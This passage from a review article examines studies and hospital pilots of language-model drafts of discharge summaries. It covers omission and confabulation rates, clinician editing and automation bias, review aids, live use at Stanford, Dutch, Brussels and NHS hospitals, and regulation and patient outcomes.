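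In London, the drafts and the clinicians' summaries described different patients, so one group could have had more difficult stays. The difference in harm between the groups was 19 percentage points. Chance alone is not a plausible explanation, because with about 650 summaries in each group it would normally shift the difference by no more than five points. A systematic imbalance is possible if the team did not assign the stays at random, but it would have to be large to explain the difference.

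Pairing also makes omissions easier to notice. At UCSF, each reviewer saw two summaries of the same stay, so a fact in one could reveal its absence from the other. Each London reviewer saw only one summary of a stay and had to find omissions by reading the record. Omissions were the model's most common fault at UCSF, so the London reviewers could have missed some of its faults, but they could have missed the clinicians' omissions just as easily.

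Each UCSF hospitalist listed every error in both narratives for 14 or 15 stays. In London, 12 doctors shared 1,294 summaries, or about 108 each if every summary had one reviewer. At an hour per record, that would be nearly three weeks of full-time work for each doctor, so some of them probably checked only the main points.

A quick check tends to favour the model because reviewers notice terse or disorganised text at once but need time to find a wrong date in a smooth paragraph. Reviewers also rated the London drafts higher for accuracy, which may be because the drafts were more accurate or because reviewers assumed that well-written text was right. A UCSF-style count of every error in a sample of about 50 London summaries would help settle this.

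**Who wrote the human summaries.** The UCSF narratives came from a single hospitalist service, and London's came from five hospitals. Goldsmith's smaller study says the residents who regularly write these documents at Imperial are in their first two years after medical school. Legault and colleagues found frequent errors in summaries by new residents in Canada. UCSF has residents too, so the contrast in experience may be smaller than it appears. Still, the London reviewers would have refused 30% of the human summaries, while the UCSF reviewers gave the physicians' narratives an average of 3.77 out of 5 for quality and rated their potential for harm as very low.

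Part of the model's advantage may come from the template in the London prompt, which clinicians had helped design. If the prompt resembled the earlier template, it specified what to include under each heading. Clinicians had written the comparison summaries during ordinary shifts, without those instructions. A good template could also improve the summaries that clinicians write themselves.

**Shorter stays.** At least half of the London patients stayed for three days or less, while every patient in the UCSF study stayed for at least three. A short stay produces fewer notes, so a model has less to overlook, as with UCSF's emergency department visits. Having fewer notes would also help the clinicians, though probably less, because they often know the patient and don't depend entirely on the notes.

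The reversal most likely happened mainly because the human summaries were weaker, which explains both its direction and the low approval rate for clinicians' summaries. Shorter stays and lighter checking probably contributed. This fits the Groningen results, where reviewers gave the physicians' summaries nearly full marks, leaving the model little room to do better, and trusted the physicians more.

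Neither result will necessarily hold at another hospital. A hospital whose summaries resemble London's may improve them by starting from a model's draft. Where physicians already write good summaries, a draft has less room to improve quality, and its omissions are more likely to make the summaries worse. Before choosing a tool, a hospital could have its own doctors judge a sample of its existing summaries blind, checking them against the patient records.

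## What happens when clinicians edit the drafts

The London doctors approved 92% of GPT-4o mini's drafts, assuming that someone would make minor changes to many of them before signing. Nearly every plan for using these tools depends on a clinician correcting the draft. Clinicians remove many errors when they edit, but they catch some kinds far more often than others.

### Why omissions are hard to correct

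A clinician who doubts a hallucinated statement, such as the cardiologist's advice in the apixaban case, can search the notes for it. But when a draft leaves out the restart, nothing in the text shows that it is missing. The clinician has to remember the restart or reread the notes from day 6, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, also concludes that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians checked drafted replies to patients' messages and caught planted omissions about as often as planted objective errors, only a quarter to a third of each. Omissions may still be harder to catch in hospital course summaries, because a hospital stay gives a clinician much more to remember.

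A catch rate that low would not be enough for hospital courses like those in the UCSF study. GPT-4 Turbo's drafts had twice as many omissions as the physicians' narratives, so editors would have to restore about half of the missing facts to match what physicians wrote without a draft.

Review can work much better when the errors are easy to see. *For the record* cites research on speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are relatively easy to catch because they often make no sense in their sentence and the person who dictated the note knows what they said.

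### How automation bias arises

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they later found it among clinicians using software that gives them advice.

Clinicians can easily come to rely too much on discharge drafts. Most statements in a draft are correct, so a clinician who checks ten of them against the notes may find no errors and check fewer the next time. The drafts are also fluent, and the review suggests that confident wording may lead readers to trust the content more than they should, although none of the studies it found tested this directly. A clinician who starts from a draft also starts from the model's selection of events, and so is less likely to ask what else happened.

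In the review's clearest measurement, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

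Those figures don't apply to discharge summaries. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and each mammogram required a single judgement, whereas a draft contains dozens of statements that a clinician can accept or change separately. But the experiment shows that a short run of correct suggestions can make specialists doubt their own reading.

In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals who used generative AI reported verifying an average of 70% of the content it drafted, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had come across errors tended to check more. The survey can't show whether people were careless or were concentrating on the passages they knew to be unreliable.

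### Less editing at NYU Langone, but more confabulations

Small and colleagues ran the most relevant editing study, because it used real hospital courses. They randomly selected 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023 and had Epic's tool write a hospital course for each. Ten residents read the patients' records for ten minutes per stay and then edited both the model's version and the physician's. They had three minutes for editing and did not know which version was which. Eight hospitalists, who also had ten minutes with the record, then compared the two edited versions without knowing which had come from the model.

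The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. They also altered the meaning of the model's text less (2.4% against 4.9%). The hospitalists compared the edited versions on a scale that appears to run from −10 to 10, where a positive number favours the version that began as a model's draft:

| Quality of the edited text | Average difference | Could be due to chance |
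|---|---|---|
| Complete | +3.00 | No |
| Concise | −1.02 | Yes |
| Cohesive | +0.70 | Yes |
| Free of confabulations | −0.98 | No |
| All four combined (−40 to 40) | +1.70 | Yes |

Reviewers at UCSF and in Groningen found the opposite of the advantage in completeness seen at NYU. The NYU ratings also varied so much that the physician's version must sometimes have been more complete. Clinicians at NYU had written and updated the physicians' versions during the stay, and these may have been weaker than a narrative written at the end.

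The residents may have edited the model's text less because it needed less correction, or because they noticed fewer of its faults. The confabulations that remained after editing suggest that missed faults are at least part of the explanation. It is unclear how large a part, because the published results don't give the number of confabulations before editing, which is needed to calculate the share the residents caught.

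The errors may have survived mainly because ten minutes is too short for residents to learn about a stay of up to eight days. *For the record* reviews simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so three minutes for a hospital course is also tight. Misplaced trust in a machine is unlikely to be the main reason, because the residents didn't know which texts came from the model, although they may have recognised its style. If the problem was time and knowledge of the patient, warning clinicians about automation bias would not solve it. The hospitalists had the same ten minutes and probably missed some confabulations too.

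In their commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner accept that a time limit is needed to imitate ward conditions. But they point out that the residents may have missed subtle errors because they had little time and didn't know the patients. In live use, a clinician who signs a draft usually knows the patient, at least from the last few days of the stay.

Subramanian and Rosner also warn that drafts could lead clinicians to make more documentation errors. The NYU results support this for confabulations but not for the text as a whole, since the combined ratings were about equal. They also worry that clinicians will eventually lose the skill of summarising, or start to imitate the model's habits, including its mistakes. A study in which each resident edits for a few hours can't test either concern, and they call for longer studies at several hospitals.

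### Edited drafts against notes written from scratch

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2025) scored unedited drafts, edited drafts and physicians' own notes for the same patients. The South Korean team gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model further medical training, then fine-tuned it on 592 discharge notes from a large hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians then wrote notes for 50 other patients without the model's drafts. After an hour's break, they edited the drafts for the same patients in a different order.

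Three other physicians rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing how each note had been written:

| | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited drafts were better than the handwritten notes on every measure. They were also more concise than the unedited drafts, but less complete and slightly less correct. The physicians seem to have shortened the drafts and lost some details. Overall, the raters still found the edited and unedited drafts equally useful. But for patients who had seen a specialist, they found the unedited draft more useful than either the edited draft or the handwritten note.

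These differences are small and may partly result from the study's design. Each rater saw the same unedited draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and could have recognised it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited drafts were still more concise than the unedited ones, but no other difference was significant. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness. The study is therefore weak evidence that editing makes a good draft worse, but it shows that editing doesn't automatically make a draft more complete.

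The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds when physicians wrote by hand to 32.0 seconds when they edited a draft. This probably overstates the saving, because the physicians always wrote by hand first and so already knew the patients when they edited. Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

For five of the six physicians, the edited note was closer to the model's draft than to the note they had written themselves about an hour earlier. On average, ROUGE-L was 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against their own note. Even physicians who have just chosen which facts to include, then, tend to keep the model's selection. This saves time, but facts missing from the draft are likely to be missing from the final note too.

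The team also found six omissions and one confabulation in the 50 drafts. The confabulation was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced one left it in. For the omissions, Song and colleagues checked the handwritten notes, not the edited ones. In 21 of 36 cases (58%), the physician had left out the same item, which the researchers take as a sign that it wasn't important. That seems reasonable, but in the other 15 cases the physician had thought the item worth including. The paper doesn't report whether those physicians put it back when they edited the draft, which would be more useful to know.

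The Kyoto trial found a larger benefit from editing. Takayama and colleagues randomly assigned 21 physicians either to edit drafts or to write without a model, so nobody summarised the same case twice. Four withdrew before starting, leaving 17. Eye specialists rated the discharge summaries out of 10 for overall quality. Edited drafts averaged 7.8, summaries by physicians alone 6.9 and unedited drafts 6.0. Editing saved an estimated 59 seconds per summary, but the true effect could range from 151 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost.

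The editors had more to improve in the Kyoto drafts than in the Seoul drafts. The Kyoto drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that the developers had chosen for speed and that filled in a template, whereas the Seoul model was trained on local physicians' notes. Two of the Kyoto raters had written the simulated records and rated half of the cases, so they may also have been better at noticing gaps. With so few physicians, the advantage of edited drafts over summaries written without a model could be due to chance, but there is stronger evidence that editing improved the drafts, which went from 6.0 to 7.8.

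### Which errors clinicians catch

Average ratings don't show which errors editors remove. A randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department counted errors by type (Yesil, *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, medRxiv preprint, October 2026). The researchers randomised 153 children and analysed 117. For 59 of them, clinicians assembled the discharge document from a standard template. For the other 58, an open model on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft and a clinician edited it.

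The trial mainly tested whether families would understand the information better, and they did not. The difference in how well their understanding matched the record was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

| Type of error | In the drafts | Corrected | Catch rate | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | 22 | 18 | 82% | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 27% | 16 |
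| Both | 44 | 24 | 55% | 20 |

Editing cut these errors from 0.76 to 0.34 per document. At most 20 of the 58 final versions (34%) contained an error, and the true number is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

The catch rates are rough because each comes from only 22 errors. The true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. But those ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two types is unlikely to be due to chance.

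This is probably because a clinician who has just treated the child knows that an invented examination never took place. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that is in the notes and often fits the sentence. In English-language notes, for example, "d/c" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue". If a note in the apixaban case listed the drug under "d/c meds", a model could write that the team had stopped it when they had sent the patient home with it. The clinician may recognise the drug and miss the error.

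Hallucinations may therefore be the easiest errors to catch only when they describe something the clinician would remember. A plausible mistake in an otherwise true statement can be nearly as hard to notice as an omission. Yesil does not report how often clinicians caught omissions.

Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but 58 edited drafts are too few to rule out serious errors in up to about 6% of such drafts.

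The trial also shows why hospitals shouldn't judge how carefully clinicians review drafts by how much they edit. Clinicians changed 48 of the 58 drafts (83%), so an administrator who tracked only edits could have concluded that the clinicians were checking thoroughly. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find the errors that got through. Someone would also have to check both against the patient's notes, because comparing the two texts shows only what the clinician changed.

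Emergency department documents are shorter than inpatient hospital courses. The Seoul physicians needed little more than a minute to write one by hand, and the physician writing one has often treated the patient within the past few hours. A hospital course may cover two weeks and the work of several teams, so it contains more statements to check and more events that the signing clinician never saw. Clinicians are therefore likely to catch a smaller share of the errors in hospital courses than they did in the paediatric trial.

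### Aids to review

**Links to the notes.** According to Subramanian and Rosner, the NYU team worked with the vendor to link statements in the draft to their sources. Subramanian and Rosner expect this to help busy clinicians find and verify information, but they give no measurements of its effect. Links make it faster to check a sentence the clinician already doubts, but they don't show which sentences to doubt. They also can't help with facts missing from the draft, because there is no sentence to link.

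*CARE* describes software that marks doubtful sentences in the draft in red, and marks sentences in the source notes in blue if they seem important and the draft doesn't appear to cover them. The developers compared reviews with and without these flags in a preliminary study of 75 clinician reviews. Clinicians themselves found 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Including omissions the software had highlighted raises the figure with flags to 79.0%. Reviews with flags took no longer.

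The flags didn't improve the final text either. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without them. Some clinicians may have decided that a highlighted sentence didn't belong in the summary, and others may have ignored the highlighting. The 79.0% measures what the software showed clinicians, whether or not they corrected it.

Another problem is how much text the software flags. For hospital courses from MIMIC, it highlighted an average of 71 sentences in the source text, or 62% of it, so a clinician who followed every flag would reread most of the record. This is partly because the labels the developers used counted so many source sentences as important. By those labels, drafts of about 17 sentences had left out around 56 important ones, far more than a concise summary could hold. The developers had also set the software to leave no more than 15% of omissions unflagged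 on average, and a looser target would produce fewer flags. Checking for hallucinations was much less work because the software flagged only two or three sentences per draft, and these included 86% of the unsupported ones.

*OmitEHR* describes software that ranks facts a draft summary may have left out. The physicians who tested it saw only the top ten for each draft, which is few enough to check before signing. More than half of these suggestions were confirmed by at least one physician, compared with a third for a system that used GPT-5-mini throughout. The physicians judged the suggestions but didn't edit the drafts, so the study doesn't show whether the list leads to better summaries.

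A hospital could also have a second model check each draft and warn the clinician only when it finds a problem. Fox and colleagues tested this on consultation notes from which they had removed a known fact. When they asked the model whether anything was wrong, it flagged these notes no more often than complete ones. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Even the second version missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions, so a clinician can't assume that a draft without a warning is complete.

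A clinician can tell the model what to correct instead of editing the draft directly. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with nine ophthalmologists who answered 144 patients' questions about cataract surgery. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. The risk of new errors would probably be greater with a hospital course. A clinician who asks for a shorter version has to check the whole text again, because the model may have cut an important detail, such as the restart of apixaban.

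## What live use in hospitals has shown

Live use shows whether clinicians ignore a model's draft, copy a paragraph from it or sign it after a quick look. Editing studies can't show this because they require clinicians to work on the draft. Hospitals in the United States, Europe and China have now reported results from live use. At two of them, clinicians used text from the drafts for nearly 60% of patients. There is much less evidence on safety, and no hospital appears to have published data on how patients fared after discharge.

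### The Stanford pilot

Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, its note-by-note workflow, from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City, California. Eleven attending hospitalists ran the unit without residents. The software, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new draft for every patient each night and emailed it to the patient's physician, who could use, edit or ignore it. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026.

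The software produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, because a patient who stayed several nights had several drafts. Physicians used text from the drafts, with edits, in 219 discharge summaries (57%). They also sent feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. The feedback form asked how much harm the unedited draft could cause and how likely that harm was:

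| Potential harm from the unedited draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, likely | 1 |
| Mild, extremely likely | 1 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) attributes missing information to events that happened after the software wrote the draft, laboratory and pathology results outside the notes it read, and information the model had but gave little weight to. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the researchers' own categories, which include missing plans for stable chronic conditions and drafts that did not fully convey doubt about a diagnosis. Leaving out that doubt could matter a good deal, since a family doctor who reads a firm diagnosis has less reason to look for another cause.

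The draft with the worst rating recorded that a patient had been switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Stanford reports that it left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated condition. A family doctor could have mistaken the tablets for the end of the treatment and let them run out. Two independent investigators later disagreed with the rating and judged that the draft posed no risk.

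### How much the safety ratings prove

The researchers concluded that such workflows, with appropriate guardrails, "may be deployed safely in clinical settings". The ratings are encouraging, but they only weakly support such a broad conclusion.

With only 100 ratings, chance alone leaves a wide range of possible rates. Physicians rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. The lowest true rate p compatible with that result, at the 95% level, is the one at which a sample of 100 would contain at least one such draft only 2.5% of the time:

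1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

This gives 0.03%. The highest compatible rate is the one at which a sample would contain no more than one such draft only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025

The upper limit is 5.4%, so a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year could have anywhere from about three to about 540 such drafts. No physician reported a potential for severe harm, but by the same method the rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

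These limits also assume that the 100 drafts were a random sample. They were not, because feedback was voluntary and covered 26% of discharges. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use. Some unused drafts were probably fine, but others may have gone unused because they were poor, and those would be largely missing from the ratings.

Physicians also reported only the errors they noticed. In the *OmitEHR* test, physicians who were given a list of possible omissions confirmed several in the average draft by the same model. At Stanford, physicians reported an omission of any kind in only a quarter of the drafts. MedAgentBrief is more thorough than the single prompt used in the *OmitEHR* test, but a gap this large probably has more to do with how carefully the physicians looked. The Stanford researchers argue that the omissions "were identifiable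 during physician review", but this had to be true of every omission in their data, because physicians could report only what they had identified.

The pilot had no comparison group for safety. Nobody rated the summaries the same physicians had written before August, so the study can't show whether omissions, which appeared in 25% of drafts, were more or less common in those earlier summaries. The published results also report no check of the 219 signed summaries for errors that remained after editing, which are the ones that reach the family doctor.

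The setting was favourable too. The patients were less severely ill than at many hospitals, and experienced physicians, not residents, checked the drafts.

### Time saved and burnout

Physicians thought they were saving far more time than the record system's logs show. More than 65% reported saving time, and nearly a third estimated saving more than 15 minutes per summary. Seven physicians had log data from before and during the pilot. Their median time per summary fell for five and rose by up to 1.5 minutes for the other two. Even the largest fall, from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, could be due to chance.

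The reported saving of 15 minutes is longer than the 10.7 minutes logged for the whole task, but the two figures may cover different work. The logs measure time spent in the discharge summary, while a physician's estimate probably includes reading the notes. If a draft made some of that reading unnecessary, the logs would miss part of the saving. They would also miss the time physicians spent reading drafts in their email. The true saving is therefore uncertain, and it would be unwise to rely on self-reported savings from other hospitals.

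Physicians did not finish their summaries sooner with the drafts. The time from discharge to completion did not change significantly for six of the seven physicians and rose by 4.3 days for the seventh.

The clearest improvement was in burnout. Ten physicians completed a survey before and after the pilot, and their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (P = 0.03). The usual cut-off for burnout is 1.33. The researchers suggest that reviewing a draft takes less mental effort than writing one from scratch, even if it takes about as long.

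Their direct measure of mental effort gives this little support, though it is plausible. Scores on the NASA Task Load Index, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 57.5 to 52.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Three of the ten physicians reported a higher load, and two had higher burnout scores. The pilot had no control group, so the fall in burnout could also reflect a quieter season or the novelty of the pilot. The researchers warn that any benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients.

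April Liang, a hospitalist at Stanford, found the drafts most useful for patients with long, complicated stays whom she had met only shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not the reason for the stay but which the family doctor needed to know about. Physicians who have just met a patient after a long, complicated stay are also the least able to notice from memory what a draft has left out.

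MedAgentBrief stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its health record vendor. The most detailed evidence from live use is therefore about software the hospital no longer runs, and it doesn't show how safe the replacement is. The Stanford researchers plan to develop a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

### Drafts at other hospitals

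The group that ran the Groningen comparison also ran a nine-week pilot at a Dutch academic hospital. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 residents and four physician assistants generated 379 drafts. They copied text from the draft in 58.5% of admissions, almost the same share as at Stanford, but the researchers could trace text from the model in only 29.1% of the final letters.

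Clinicians may have rewritten the drafts they copied beyond recognition, in which case the drafts were still useful as starting points. Or they may have pasted the text in and then deleted most of it, which may have slowed them down. A hospital that counts only how often clinicians copy drafts can't distinguish between these cases.

In the Dutch survey, 20 of 23 users (86.9%) said they spent less time on documentation, and 21 (91.3%) wanted to keep using the tool. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that this time remains difficult to measure accurately.

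A hospital in Zhejiang, China, reported a saving of about 40%, again estimated by the physicians themselves. The tool described in *MedCT* (2025) used a version of Llama 3.1 with further medical training, and a graph of medical knowledge to limit hallucinations. It condensed a detailed hospital course and the discharge diagnosis into a brief hospital course, so, as with MIMIC-IV-BHC, much of the work of establishing what happened was already complete.

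England's National Health Service (NHS) may deploy summary drafting on the largest scale. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used its own drafting tool since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally through its shared data platform. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026) reports that the tool was in use at two London trusts by spring 2026.

The trust's team described its experience in April 2026 to an advisory group of doctors' organisations, patient representatives and regulators. The minutes of that meeting, NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), record time savings of 30–40%, better summaries and no safety problems in audits after discharge. They don't include the number of summaries audited or how time was measured, so outsiders can't judge how strong these results are.

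The London tool leaves the clinician to write about medication changes, what the team told the patient in person, and when the patient should seek help. In the apixaban case, the clinician would be responsible for writing about the restart even if the notes didn't yet mention it. The clinician could still forget, but a fluent draft wouldn't make the medication section look finished.

Doctors' organisations want stronger evidence before the national launch of an AI discharge summary tool. The Royal College of General Practitioners, whose members receive many of these summaries, asks for an independent evaluation showing that the tool is at least as safe as current practice, according to *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (Digital Health News, 2026). The college also wants the tool tested in high-pressure settings and the findings published in full. The British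 Medical Association, the doctors' union, is concerned about the speed of the rollout despite assurances that a clinician will sign every summary.

### Monitoring after launch

The Stanford ratings came from a ten-week pilot in which researchers were asking for feedback. Experience at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, suggests that such feedback mostly stops once a tool becomes routine. The hospital's assistant is a chatbot inside the patient record. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open model, on the hospital's own server. Summarising and writing notes made up nearly half of its use, though it isn't a dedicated tool for hospital courses.

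In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel first tested a language model assistant for a month with 28 physicians, 18 of whom used it daily. The physicians rated 47 of its 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. They rated less than 1% of the answers, submitting only 190 ratings when the pilot's rate would have produced more than 1,100.

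Griot and colleagues suggest that the volunteers in the pilot were unusually keen and knew that researchers were watching them. They also point out that busy clinicians have little reason to rate an answer that is good enough. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the tool has improved, that clinicians have stopped reporting problems, or that they have stopped noticing them.

The pilot's ratings were ambiguous. One physician marked a summary as a hallucination because it said the team was considering palliative care, which the notes did not mention, but added that the statement was true. Omission was the most common reason given for negative ratings. One omission occurred because the software had no access to pathology results, a gap that Stanford also found.

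Griot and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of conversations and using a second model to look for unsafe answers. Random samples avoid the bias of voluntary feedback, but they have to be large to reveal rare errors. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n drafts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

An audit of 50 drafts would have only a 39% chance of finding at least one. A hospital would need to check about 300 drafts to raise that chance to 95%, and both figures assume that the auditors would recognise it.

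A model could do part of the checking. Grolleau and colleagues propose using their panel of language models for continuous safety monitoring. But the panel depends on physicians to choose the key facts, so a hospital would need either to have physicians keep doing this for a sample of patients or to show that a model can choose the facts as well as they do.

DIHI (2026), the annual report of Duke University's health innovation institute, describes software with a narrower task: writing a note at discharge about a patient's social needs. It had covered 13,491 hospital stays by the time of the report. Clinicians continued to grade the notes, and their average quality scores stayed above 4.75 out of 5 over the first six months. An average that high could still include a few bad notes, so a hospital also needs to track the lowest scores.

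NHS England told its advisory group that clinicians may check less carefully as they get used to the tool. NHS England plans to audit samples over time and to add controls where short review times or editing patterns suggest unsafe use. Very short review times are a reasonable warning sign, but editing patterns are less reliable, as the paediatric emergency trial showed.

### Responsibility and regulation

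According to the April minutes, NHS clinicians "remain fully responsible for the content" of the summary and have to review, edit and finalise the draft before it goes to the patient and the family doctor. NHS England describes the tool as administrative support that does not replace clinical decisions.

The rule settles who is accountable, but it doesn't make a missing fact easier to notice. It also gives the hospital and the developer less reason to improve a tool if the clinician is blamed for every error that gets through. Henrietta Hughes, England's patient safety commissioner, said in the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that patients want to know when clinicians use AI and who is accountable if things go wrong.

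A drafting tool can count as a medical device in the UK. NHS England places its tool in Class I, the lowest-risk class. Its regulatory affairs team confirmed the classification in January 2025, and NHS England has discussed it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes Tortus's consultation software as a "self-declared" Class I device. Manufacturers can generally assign a product to Class I themselves, without outside assessment, so the classification is not evidence that a regulator has tested the drafts.

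A product's device class depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Software that condenses existing notes is easier to present as administrative than software that also proposes treatment. The Brussels hospital declared its assistant in the higher Class IIa, perhaps because clinicians can also ask it for help with diagnoses. The hospital relied on a European rule that lets hospitals develop devices for their own use if the devices meet the safety requirements.

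At the April meeting, a member from the British Medical Association questioned whether Class I was still appropriate for the NHS tool, and whether a general-purpose language model should draft clinical documents at all. A member from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, replied that clinicians using AI tools outside NHS control posed the greater risk. That is a fair reason to offer an approved tool, but it isn't evidence that a particular tool is accurate enough.

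Regulators also have to decide how to handle changes to the model, since a safety study of one version may not apply to the next. The MHRA's AI Airlock, a programme that tests new rules on real products, has used a language-model tool to explore how developers could agree on updates in advance, according to the NHS's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. NHS England also has a project on safe summarisation in the programme.

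### Effects on patients

Hospitals adopt these tools partly hoping that better summaries will prevent harm after discharge. NEJM Journal Watch notes that high-quality summaries are associated with fewer medication errors and readmissions, but this doesn't show that the summaries caused the difference.

No study of hospital course drafts in live use appears to have measured readmissions, medication errors or missed follow-up. The Stanford pilot measured potential harm, use, time and physicians' wellbeing. Griot and colleagues chose not to collect patient outcomes because they were studying whether clinicians would adopt the assistant. The Kyoto trial by Takayama and colleagues assessed time and quality. NHS England reported early signs that patients were receiving fuller and more readable summaries, but had no figures on patients' experience. The closest result is from the paediatric emergency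 trial, where edited drafts did not improve families' understanding.

Readmissions are hard to study because a summary can prevent only some of them. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the readmission rates without and with the tool. If 15% of patients normally return within a month and the tool cuts this to 12%, the trial needs about 2,000 patients per group. If the tool cuts it only to 14%, the trial needs about 19,400. Stanford's pilot had 384 discharges and no control group.

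Medication errors and missed follow-up would be more practical to measure because they are closer to the summary's purpose. Researchers could randomly assign hospital stays to have their summaries written with or without a model's draft. A month later, they could check whether the family doctor's medication list matches what the hospital intended and whether someone has followed up on outstanding tests. In the apixaban case, they would find out whether the patient was taking the drug.
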